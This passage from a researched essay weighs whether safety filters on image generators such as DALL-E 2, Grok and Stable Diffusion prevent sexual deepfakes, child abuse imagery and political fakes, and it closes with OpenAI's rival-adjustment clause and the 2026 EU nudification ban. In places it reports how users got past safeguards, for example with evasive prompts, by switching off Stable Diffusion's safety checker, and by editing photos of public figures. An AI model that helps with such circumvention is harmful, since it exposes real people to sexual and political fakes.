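The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results of the group's AI-assisted analysis: 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of these probably showed children. Applying the same share to the whole gives

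(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

With a random sample this large, chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point either way. The estimate of about 23,000 for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The estimate of 3 million depends more on the group's definitions than on chance. The group counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether the person had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million may therefore include pictures that people altered of themselves, as Musk had, and pictures made from photographs that already showed swimwear.

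Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times made a narrower estimate. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that identified women and another that identified sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined an earlier sample, which included a few days before the editing feature was released.

| Source | Period of the images examined | Images examined | What the source counted | Share |
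|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

Even the lowest share implies at least 1.8 million images in nine days.

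On 8 January, X limited image-making on its site to paying users. This significantly reduced the number of images, though Conger and colleagues do not give the later total. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people in photographs, according to The Independent. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

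Several of Grok's rivals did better. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described WIRED tests in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the problematic prompts, while Google's Gemini accepted one.

The surge is hard to reconcile with Farid's claim. Open generators and undressing apps were available throughout December. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using them, Grok would have attracted only existing abusers, and there would have to be a remarkable number of them. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can see what people make privately with an app, and Grok may have brought some existing abuse into the open. But most people who used Grok this way had probably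 never gone to the trouble of finding an unfiltered tool.

Grok is imperfect evidence of what DALL-E 2's filters prevented. It edited photographs of real people, whereas DALL-E 2 mainly generated images from text and refused uploads of realistic faces for part of 2022. People could also use Grok without a separate account or installation, because its button appeared with the photographs they were already viewing.

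Above all, Grok published its pictures on a social network, often where the woman pictured would see them. That gave abusers an audience, and each picture advertised the feature to more people. A private generator without filters would probably have attracted fewer abusers. The fall in January is also difficult to attribute to a filter, because X began by charging for the feature. Payment deters casual users and makes users easier to identify, with or without a filter.

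### Small obstacles and casual abusers

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one unsafe model makes other safeguards pointless. They point to online piracy, where determined people can always find a free copy of a film, but one study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison supports the point that inconvenience changes behaviour. However, someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague may search harder because, unlike a would-be pirate who can buy the film, they have no legal substitute.

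The argument for filtering is more persuasive when the abusers are teenagers, as many are, because a refusal might stop a teenager who is acting on impulse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 that affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

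But the same source describes a Spanish case in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of undressing apps. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. DALL-E 2's filters could not protect these girls, because the boys had an easy alternative. Filters on popular services probably still prevent many intimate images, as the Grok surge suggests, but they prevent fewer as undressing tools become easier to find and use. DALL-E 2's filters were likely most valuable in 2022, when the alternative still took some skill.

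### Child sexual abuse material

Farid's claim fits committed child abusers better. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to find and remove abuse images online, calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate such images. The models run offline, accept any prompt and keep no record that a company could hand to the police. The foundation's analysts found 202 altered models on one dark web forum. Users had trained some of them on pictures of known victims.

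Offenders on such forums warn each other against hosted services, including Grok, and some forums ban members who try to use them. Their stated reason is the risk of being traced. The hosted service's records deter these people, and they can use the open model instead. They hardly appear in B because they never send the requests that a filter would block, so better prompt filters at OpenAI would make almost no difference to them.

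Other offenders are less careful. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the foundation found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's app. The 101 pictures in the Grok sample and the 53 or so requests in the Hugging Face test also came from people using someone else's server. Filters can stop these people, at least at first, and a service that keeps records can report them.

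*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The foundation also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

These totals are a poor measure of displacement. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the foundation's video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts believe that some offenders moved from still images to video in 2025, as open video models spread, so a count of images alone can miss part of the change. The totals also don't show which generator made each image, or whether the person using it had ever tried a filtered generator.

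Reports from children themselves have risen too. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports to a British removal service about sexual images they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

### Political fakes

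The evidence is thinnest for political fakes. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies of the risks from open models and judged six incomplete, including the one on disinformation. Those six did not show that open models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong. For intimate images, however, they found the marginal risk "considerable".

Counting images is also less useful here. Each fake nude harms the person it shows, so preventing 760 out of 1,000 is a real achievement. A false picture of a candidate may need to be made only once, after which thousands of people can share it. Suppose that 20 people want the same fake, a filter blocks them all, and each has the invented 24% chance (0.3 × 0.8) of making it elsewhere. The chance that at least one succeeds is

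1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 0.996

or 99.6%. Farid's claim is therefore much stronger for a fake that needs only one maker. A filter can still reduce the number of different fakes in circulation, and it can stop people who want to make a picture for a joke and don't care enough to install anything. But a professional propagandist has time, skill and a choice of tools, including Photoshop.

Some forgers no longer need to switch to an unfiltered generator, because a hosted service will make the picture for them. OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures by default in 2025, and in 2026 NewsGuard's testers got false election images from OpenAI's generator in most of their attempts.

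In the KQED interview, Farid also worried about the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that any recording could be artificial, a dishonest person can dismiss a real one as fake. His example was Donald Trump, who got into trouble over a recording of his remarks about women and later called it fake. Filters on DALL-E 2 could do little about this, since people only have to know that convincing fakes are possible.

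## Whether the two releases hastened each other

DALL-E 2's filters did less good if DALL-E 2 helped bring about a generator without them. Stable Diffusion became available for anyone to download 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and OpenAI dropped its waitlist 37 days later. These dates are consistent with DALL-E 2 inspiring an imitator whose release then forced OpenAI to drop the waitlist. They are also consistent with each company following its own plans.

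### The case against OpenAI

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in late 2022 that OpenAI shared responsibility for the harm people did with Stable Diffusion. Their paper, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, listed ten precautions OpenAI had taken with DALL-E 2, from cleaning the training data to banning persistent offenders, which they thought had worked very well. On Reddit they found people who had tried to get pornography with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts.

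Critics complained that OpenAI had shown what such a model could do and had published much of its method. Even without a published method, they argued, a successful demonstration makes it easier for imitators to raise money, because investors already know the technology is possible. An imitator then doesn't have to follow the first developer's rules. Neither Stability AI nor the people who downloaded Stable Diffusion had to apply for access to DALL-E 2 or accept its content policy.

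From this, Casper and colleagues concluded that a developer should answer for all the foreseeable results of a release, including what imitators do. They thought OpenAI could have foreseen that others would copy DALL-E 2, because others had already copied its text generator, GPT-3. They wanted researchers to do less work on risky capabilities and to consider keeping their methods secret. They also wanted regulators to concentrate on the first developers to build a new capability, who are few and need a great deal of money and talent. In a shorter version of the argument, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, they added that nobody should build a general-purpose model that can't be restricted in practice.

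A reader objected in the comments that somebody else would have built such a generator anyway, which the three researchers had partly anticipated. They accepted that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that a delay would have given regulation and safety research time to catch up. They also objected to companies that made large profits while claiming to be blameless. They hoped that the same sequence of events could still be avoided with more dangerous systems.

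They advised against risky work, except when an advance is bound to come within a certain time and the only choice is between a safer version and a more dangerous one. OpenAI could say that DALL-E 2 fits this exception. That argument depends on how much later Stable Diffusion would have appeared without DALL-E 2, which neither the researchers nor their critics estimated.

OpenAI warned in its system card, the published analysis of DALL-E 2's risks, that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics", as quoted by Vox. This warning is more specific than the passing remark, in the same document, that the system might speed up both good and bad uses of generated pictures. Casper and colleagues were therefore not quite fair when they also accused OpenAI of ignoring imitation apart from that remark.

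The researchers were right that this is very little for such a thorough document. OpenAI named the risk without estimating it, and none of its ten precautions except withholding the weights did much to address it. The warning also weakens OpenAI's defence, because the company can hardly call a consequence unforeseeable after predicting it in writing.

### The research behind Stable Diffusion

Most of what went into Stable Diffusion existed before April 2022. The latent diffusion paper had appeared in December 2021. When Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, its chief executive called the model a continuation of that paper and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. He wrote this during a public dispute with Stability AI, so he had a reason to stress Runway's part. But Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser led the work on both the paper and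 Stable Diffusion, which supports his account.

The training pictures were ready too. LAION had published a collection of 400 million captioned pictures in August 2021 and one of more than five billion at the end of March 2022, a week before OpenAI's announcement.

Stability AI was also paying for open image generation before DALL-E 2 appeared. On Stable Diffusion's origins, Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* refers readers to Runway's research and to an interview in which Emad Mostaque described breakthroughs in December 2021 with CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned pictures. Casper and colleagues note that the company, founded in 2020, opened a Twitter account only in July 2022. That date shows when the company began seeking publicity but is little evidence of when the work began.

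Other groups were developing similar image generators before DALL-E 2 was released. OpenAI and the Munich group published diffusion models that followed written prompts at almost the same time, since OpenAI's timeline dates the first paper on GLIDE to late 2021. In *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger*, Tiku (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 dazzled the public and that Google and Meta quickly revealed they had been developing similar systems. DALL-E 2 may have hurried those announcements, but Google could hardly have started Imagen after DALL-E 2 came out in April and described the finished model in May.

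According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. Its launch announcement credited latent diffusion first, then the work of its own developer Katherine Crowson, then DALL-E 2, Imagen and "many others".

However, Stable Diffusion's design takes little from DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 first turns the prompt into the list of numbers that CLIP would give to a matching picture, then draws a picture from that list. Stable Diffusion skips that stage, running the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and giving the result straight to the image model. The developers' model card credits the idea of using a fixed, ready-made text encoder to the Imagen paper, which Google published three months before anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

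OpenAI's most direct contribution to Stable Diffusion was CLIP, which it released in January 2021 when it announced the first DALL-E. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to process prompts, and its safety checker used CLIP to recognise sexual pictures. LAION had also used it to remove pictures that did not match their captions. The developers could have managed without CLIP, since Imagen used an encoder trained only on text, and version 2.0 used a replacement for CLIP that LAION had trained. But the replacement took time to make, and in August 2022 OpenAI's version was good, free and familiar. CLIP had been public for 15 months when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so no filter or waitlist on DALL-E 2 could have kept it from the developers.

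Stability AI could have seen DALL-E 2 in April, decided to pay for a large training run, and still finished by August, so the origins of the research do not settle the question of timing. Training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor hours, which comes to about 24 days on the 256 processors used. DALL-E 2 had also shown that millions of people wanted such a tool, which would encourage any start-up to hurry.

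DALL-E 2 therefore probably hastened Stable Diffusion's release by some months and brought it a larger audience. Without DALL-E 2, a longer delay seems unlikely because the method, the images and a willing sponsor were all available by March. A few more months would have helped the victims of sexual fakes only if somebody had used the time to protect them. Maarten Sap, a member of OpenAI's red team, told Tiku that the United States was "really behind" on laws against harmful uses of the technology.

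"Copycat" is therefore a poor description of how Stable Diffusion came about. A weaker charge of shared responsibility still holds, but it applies mainly to OpenAI's earlier open research, and equally to Google's paper on Imagen. To avoid that responsibility, both companies would have had to stop publishing tools and methods that many other researchers used harmlessly. OpenAI itself had used CLIP to correct the bias that its data filter caused.

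### Competitive pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI said it could end the waitlist because its filters had improved. In covering the decision, VentureBeat mentioned Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as more accessible competitors, and The Verge's *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately* noted that the two had been drawing attention away from DALL-E. Mostaque was mocking OpenAI's filters at the time. The Verge quotes him calling it an "asshole move" to refuse prompts that contained words such as "Ukraine".

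The 37-day gap is weak evidence that Stable Diffusion hastened the decision. Before the open release, OpenAI had already allowed users to share realistic faces in June and begun inviting a million people in July. If a rival hurried the July step, it was more likely Midjourney, since it had opened to the public only days earlier. By late August OpenAI was already widening access quickly, so its next step would have come soon after almost any event.

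OpenAI did not say in its announcement when it had planned to end the waitlist or how many people were still on it, though either fact would help explain the timing. Between late August and 28 September, the number of users rose from just over a million to 1.5 million, roughly 100,000 a week. At that rate, a queue of 200,000 people would have cleared within two weeks anyway. If three million were waiting, the queue would have lasted another 30 weeks, and admitting everyone at once would look much more like a response to something.

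Some of OpenAI's staff were already worried about rivals in April, four months before the release of Stable Diffusion. Miles Brundage, the company's head of policy research, told Vox that month that some researchers were keen to get DALL-E 2 out "because they were seeing that others were catching up".

According to Doria's summary of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, the company's product teams said it had to release systems both to learn about harm and to stay relevant. The safety teams replied that a company which believed its technology might end civilisation could not behave like a normal start-up. They were at a disadvantage because they had to justify delay with harms that had not yet happened, while the product teams could point to users and revenue. Mira Murati settled the argument for a while by releasing DALL-E 2 as a "low-key research preview".

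Doria's account of this dispute does not mention Stable Diffusion, but it does include a clearer case of a rival changing OpenAI's schedule that same autumn. Rumours that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot led OpenAI's executives to rush out ChatGPT in November 2022 instead of waiting for a better model. This makes it easier to believe that they made a similar decision about DALL-E 2's waitlist, but it is not evidence that they did.

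Court papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its leaders were thinking about Stability AI in particular. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces 2022 messages in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained that the company's open-source efforts were "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead. But she also wrote that rushing something out within weeks because Stability AI was about to publish a similar model was "not in line at all with my motivations". Her objection suggests that someone had proposed doing so, or that she feared someone would.

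Three days after the waitlist ended, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. In the email, which Willison (2026) quotes, he wanted to do this "before Stability or someone else does". He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new projects to raise money.

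The messages and the email concern open releases, and the email is about language models, so neither explains the end of the waitlist. But they show that, in the same week the company was attributing wider access to better safety, OpenAI's leaders saw release as something they could use against a competitor. OpenAI did not always act on such talk. It published no open-weight language model until August 2025. It did publish the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022, and Latent Space reports speculation that enthusiasm for Stable Diffusion influenced that decision.

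Competition almost certainly made OpenAI more eager to widen access, but it is unknown how much Stable Diffusion moved the date. OpenAI's own explanation, that improved filters allowed wider access, could also be true.

### Filters as a condition of release

Taken at face value, OpenAI's statements also suggest that without filters, DALL-E 2 would have reached the public much later or not at all. In describing its data filters, the company wrote that it "needed to reduce the risks" to share DALL-E 2 with a broad audience. Jang's update in May and the September announcement both tied wider access to better safeguards.

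If OpenAI would not have opened the service without the filters, then the filters made possible the millions of harmless pictures that people enjoyed and used in their work, the few harmful ones that slipped through, and whatever encouragement DALL-E 2 gave to its imitators. The attempts to make harmful pictures that the filters blocked should not count as harm prevented, because without the filters there would have been no service on which to make them.

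On this view, good filters can increase total harm if they persuade a cautious developer to release a generator it would otherwise have withheld. The filters may still be worth having, because the harmless pictures have value. A critic of Casper and colleagues compared image generators to film, which people also use for propaganda but few would give up. Casper and colleagues replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and doubted that image generators would match it. Another commenter answered that generators could replace slides full of text with clear illustrations.

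Google's decision to withhold Imagen partly supports the view, because it shows that at least one large company treated safety as a condition of release. But Google had the staff and money to build filters like OpenAI's and still chose to wait, so filters alone were not enough to bring about a release. OpenAI was also more willing to learn from the public's mistakes, and perhaps needed a product more.

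OpenAI's conduct gives further reason for doubt. Vox reports that the company had released GPT-3 to selected commercial developers knowing that the model associated Muslims with violence. With DALL-E 2, the red team recommended removing the ability to generate or upload realistic faces. OpenAI kept face generation, and Murati told Tiku that removing it would have kept the company from working out how to offer it safely. If OpenAI had treated safety as a strict condition of release, it would have solved that problem first.

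The filters were also still letting prohibited images through when OpenAI declared them good enough. For an article that appeared on the day the waitlist ended, Tiku uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although OpenAI prohibited pictures of public figures. DALL-E 2 also produced realistic pictures of Black Lives Matter protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. These were only a few tests by one journalist, but they covered uses that OpenAI said it was preventing.

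Other companies released generators with much weaker safeguards. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, told Tiku that users should keep their pictures to roughly PG-13, a looser American film rating than the G that OpenAI required. The company had 40 moderators for a chat server that reached its limit of two million members. In mid-July a user reported finding sexual pictures of children there, some on the public feed. Midjourney dealt with the report and later added more filters.

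The industry clearly did not require filters for release. OpenAI probably did, although it interpreted the requirement loosely. The filters gave its safety staff a reason to agree and its executives an answer for journalists, and they let the company release its model earlier than Google did. If OpenAI had also held back, Midjourney would still have opened in July, and Stable Diffusion would probably have followed within months.

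### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Any one of several well-meaning parties can take an action without the others' agreement. Each judges for itself whether the action would be beneficial, and each may be wrong, so the decision falls to whichever party is most optimistic. If the action is in fact harmful, a group will take it more often than a single careful member would.

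With n developers who decide independently, each releasing with probability p, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five developers who each have a 20% chance of releasing, this gives

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. Four out of five may show restraint, and the public still gets the model. Casper and colleagues' readers drew the same lesson for more dangerous systems, where one of them wrote that the risk "only depends on the least-safe actor".

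Image developers in 2022 did not decide independently, so the figure is only a starting point. They read the same papers, heard the same warnings and often drew on the same data, which tends to make them cautious or bold together. Suppose that the whole field is in a cautious mood half the time, when nobody releases, and in a bold mood the other half, when each developer has a 40% chance of releasing. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one release falls to

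0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.46

or 46%.

Developers also react to each other, which can push the figure the other way. If four developers each have a 20% chance of releasing, the chance of at least one release is 59%. If a fifth developer's preview impresses them enough to double each one's chance to 40%, that chance rises to 87%. Casper and colleagues feared this effect from DALL-E 2. A preview on a closed server can have it even if the company never publishes the model's weights.

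In his email, Altman assumed the opposite, that a release makes others less likely to follow. Both views could be right about different kinds of release. DALL-E 2 showed that millions of people wanted an image generator but left most of them on a waitlist, which encouraged competitors. A free model that anyone can run leaves later models with less to offer. Stable Diffusion may therefore have discouraged some rivals from releasing open models, although by then the harm that concerned Casper and colleagues was already possible.

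The argument also depends on release being a mistake. Mostaque thought that Stable Diffusion would do far more good than harm, and if he was right, the same formula applies to one bold developer overcoming the others' excessive caution. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that each party give weight to the rest of the group's views before it acts alone. But Mostaque knew that OpenAI and Google favoured caution, and he objected to that caution.

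Two months later, Stability AI was itself holding back a release, version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, said that regulators and the public wanted more attention to misuse. Runway published the model anyway. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property, according to julien-c, and then withdrew the request. The licence Stability AI had promoted in August let anyone share the model and models derived from it, so one partner could not stop another from releasing it.

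## Rules for developers whose rivals have no filters

Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion while Stability AI was still holding it back, so Stability AI's caution achieved little. When a rival is less careful, a developer can relax its own safeguards, or lawmakers can require safeguards of everyone. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its rules in that situation. In 2026, the European Union chose a common minimum, but only for sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material.

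### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. If a model reaches the "High" level, meaning it could make an existing route to such harm easier, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying the model. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

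OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, includes an exception. If another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised that it would then:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
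- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

The exception does not apply to fake pictures, because the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion risks to its other policies, which Fortune (2025) described as making disinformation tests voluntary. OpenAI therefore did not have to meet any of these four conditions when it relaxed its image rules in March 2025. But the exception addresses the same problem that Stable Diffusion posed for DALL-E 2.

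The case for the clause rests on marginal risk, since OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm if a rival already gives the same dangerous help. Strict rules can even increase harm if they drive people to a worse service. Suppose that a careful service blocks 95% of harmful requests and its rival blocks 50%. If 200 of 1,000 harmful requests move to the rival, 140 succeed:

800 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.5 = 140

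If the careful service relaxes its filters to block 90% of requests and keeps all 1,000, only 100 succeed. But if strict filters would have driven away only 50 requests, about 73 in total would have succeeded, so relaxing the filters makes things worse. The argument therefore depends on how many people would leave, which is very hard to measure.

Fortune lists the clause among critics' objections to the update. The clause could start a race to lower standards, in which one company relaxes its rules and the next treats the lower level as normal. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival, but if the rival has no filters, any filter would meet that promise. The promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully is stronger, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself and has published no figure for a meaningful increase. If it considered a 10% rise too small to matter and made five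 such adjustments, the risk would grow by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions because outsiders can only challenge a decision they know about. Without that duty, companies under competitive pressure could lower their standards without telling anyone.

Under these conditions, OpenAI probably could not have dropped DALL-E 2's filters in August 2022. Stable Diffusion had clearly changed the risks, but dropping the filters would still have added to the number of sexual fakes, if the surge on Grok is any guide to how many people will misuse a convenient tool. Anyone who accepts Hany Farid's claim that only the least restricted tool matters would reach the opposite conclusion. The clause requires OpenAI to estimate displacement but does not make the estimate easier.

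OpenAI also worries about different people under the framework. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon is more determined than a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, and more likely to switch to an unsafe model. That strengthens the case for adjustment, but a single additional success could be catastrophic.

### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to those banned by the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had not proposed the addition. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar ban at the same time. This was two months after the Grok episode.

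Existing law left a gap. The EU's Digital Services Act governs online platforms and search engines, so the Commission could investigate X over Grok. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that a separate undressing app may fall outside the Act. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, supported the ban partly because the Act deals mainly with the spread of nudified images.

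The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and those that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent.

The ban defines an intimate image narrowly, as one that shows sexually explicit activity or exposes certain body parts, such as the genitals, buttocks or female breasts. In the preamble, the European Union expressly excludes partial nudity that does not reveal these parts. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would therefore be lawful under this ban, however much they distressed the women in them. The ban also does not cover political fakes or violent images, both of which OpenAI tried to block in DALL-E 2.

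A company that offers an AI system in the EU breaks the ban if it intends the system to make the forbidden material, as the maker of an undressing app does. This is one of two ways to break it. A company may still offer a system for making intimate pictures of real adults if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. AlgorithmWatch had wanted a mandatory consent request for any depiction of a real person.

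A general-purpose image generator can break the ban without any such intention, if all of these are true:

- The system's design, training or features make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse.

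The preamble lists safeguards a company could use, including cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and generated images, restricting use and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, except those that require significant technical modification.

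OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer give OpenAI a reason to do less. This EU standard works in the opposite direction, because the most careful developers help to define the state of the art. A better filter at OpenAI can therefore raise what the law requires of xAI, but only if the safeguard is also reasonable for xAI's particular system.

People who use an AI system break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material, not if they make it by accident or use a badly guarded generator for ordinary purposes. Alexandersson (2026) states in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights blog, that the ban on use also covers private individuals. That is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer", its term for a user, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who made such material at home would more likely be liable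 under criminal law.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. But for small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable business.

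The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules against companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and against systems inside the largest platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, probably including small apps that run on someone else's model.

### The 2022 releases under the European test

The table below applies the test to a service built like DALL-E 2 and to weights published like those of two versions of Stable Diffusion, as if their developers had first offered them in the EU this December. The answers are only an interpretation of the text.

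| Question | Service like DALL-E 2 | Weights like Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Weights like Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer intend it to make the forbidden material? | No | No | No |
| Is such material foreseeable and reproducible? | Unlikely without face uploads, likelier with them | Yes, at least for celebrities | Much less so |
| Can users get it without significant technical modification? | Only by getting past the filters | Yes, by switching off the safety checker | Probably not |
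| Are the safeguards adequate? | Yes, if they match those of 2026 | Probably not | Arguable |
| Likely result | Lawful | Banned, if the release counts as an AI system | Probably lawful |

DALL-E 2's safeguards closely match the EU's list. But the legal benchmark is the state of the art, which has advanced since 2022, so an exact copy of the old filters might fail. The service also became riskier in September 2022, when OpenAI let users upload and edit faces. After that, its defence would have depended on how well its new filters caught attempts to undress someone in a photo.

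For Stable Diffusion, a court would first have to decide whether the ban applies, because it covers AI systems and a file of weights is only part of one. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not extend to banned practices, but Alexandersson considers it uncertain whether distributing weights alone falls under the ban. The developers of version 1.4 also published a safety checker and code to run the model, which together with the weights look much more like a finished system.

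If the ban applies, the safety checker would be a poor defence. The European Union does not define "significant technical modification", but switching off a filter that the developers invited users to adjust can hardly qualify. Fakes were also foreseeable, because people had already made them with the leaked model before the public release.

Fine-tuning is a harder case. Somebody who wanted to make an explicit fake of a private person with version 2.0 had to retrain the model first, which seems a natural example of significant modification. But if an app reduces retraining to pressing a button, a court may no longer consider the modification significant. Anyone who publishes the altered model as a finished undressing tool could also break the ban, whether or not the original developer did.

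On this reading, the law gives open developers a strong reason to filter their training data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0.

### Objections to the ban

Developers can fairly complain that they do not know what "adequate" means, because the regulation gives no number. Filters that stop 96% of forbidden pictures, as OpenAI's did in its own test, could still leave many victims on a popular service. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies have had to comply since 2 December without final guidelines.

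A company could meet almost any fixed numerical threshold by choosing easy test prompts, and a threshold set in 2026 would soon be too low. A flexible standard avoids both problems, but it leaves a small developer less sure whether it complies than a large one with lawyers and a testing team.

Others object to holding a developer responsible for what strangers do with its product, as Stability AI did when it compared image generators with paintbrushes. The comparison is weak here because an image generator can produce a convincing nude of a stranger in seconds, which a paintbrush cannot do. The ban partly accommodates this objection, because a developer with adequate safeguards does not break it when a user finds a way around them. The European Union also describes the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression, since it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not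 consented.

The effect on open development is more worrying, because developers are expected to correct misuse under the ban, and a publisher of open weights cannot change the copies people already have. The preamble makes some allowance for this. Corrections are to be judged in light of how the developer distributed the system, and the ban should not stop developers from building technical capabilities. A university group may still decide that the legal risk of publishing an image model is too great. If so, researchers would lose models they could inspect, while anonymous hobbyists would continue as before.

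Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, worry instead that the ban will cover too little. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight of those 50 had manipulated images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, where a politician's portrait or biography stood beside a link to an undressing app. These sites don't generate images themselves, so a ban on AI systems does not clearly cover them.

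The same difficulty arises with websites that host models, such as Hugging Face. The ban applies to whoever offers or uses an AI system. A company that only stores other people's files could argue that it does neither, though the argument is weaker if it also runs the model on its own servers.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to enforce the ban against the misuse of open-weight models and to require hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to check their customers. Models banned from Civitai moved to Hugging Face, which is a good argument for applying the requirement to every host at once.

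### American laws

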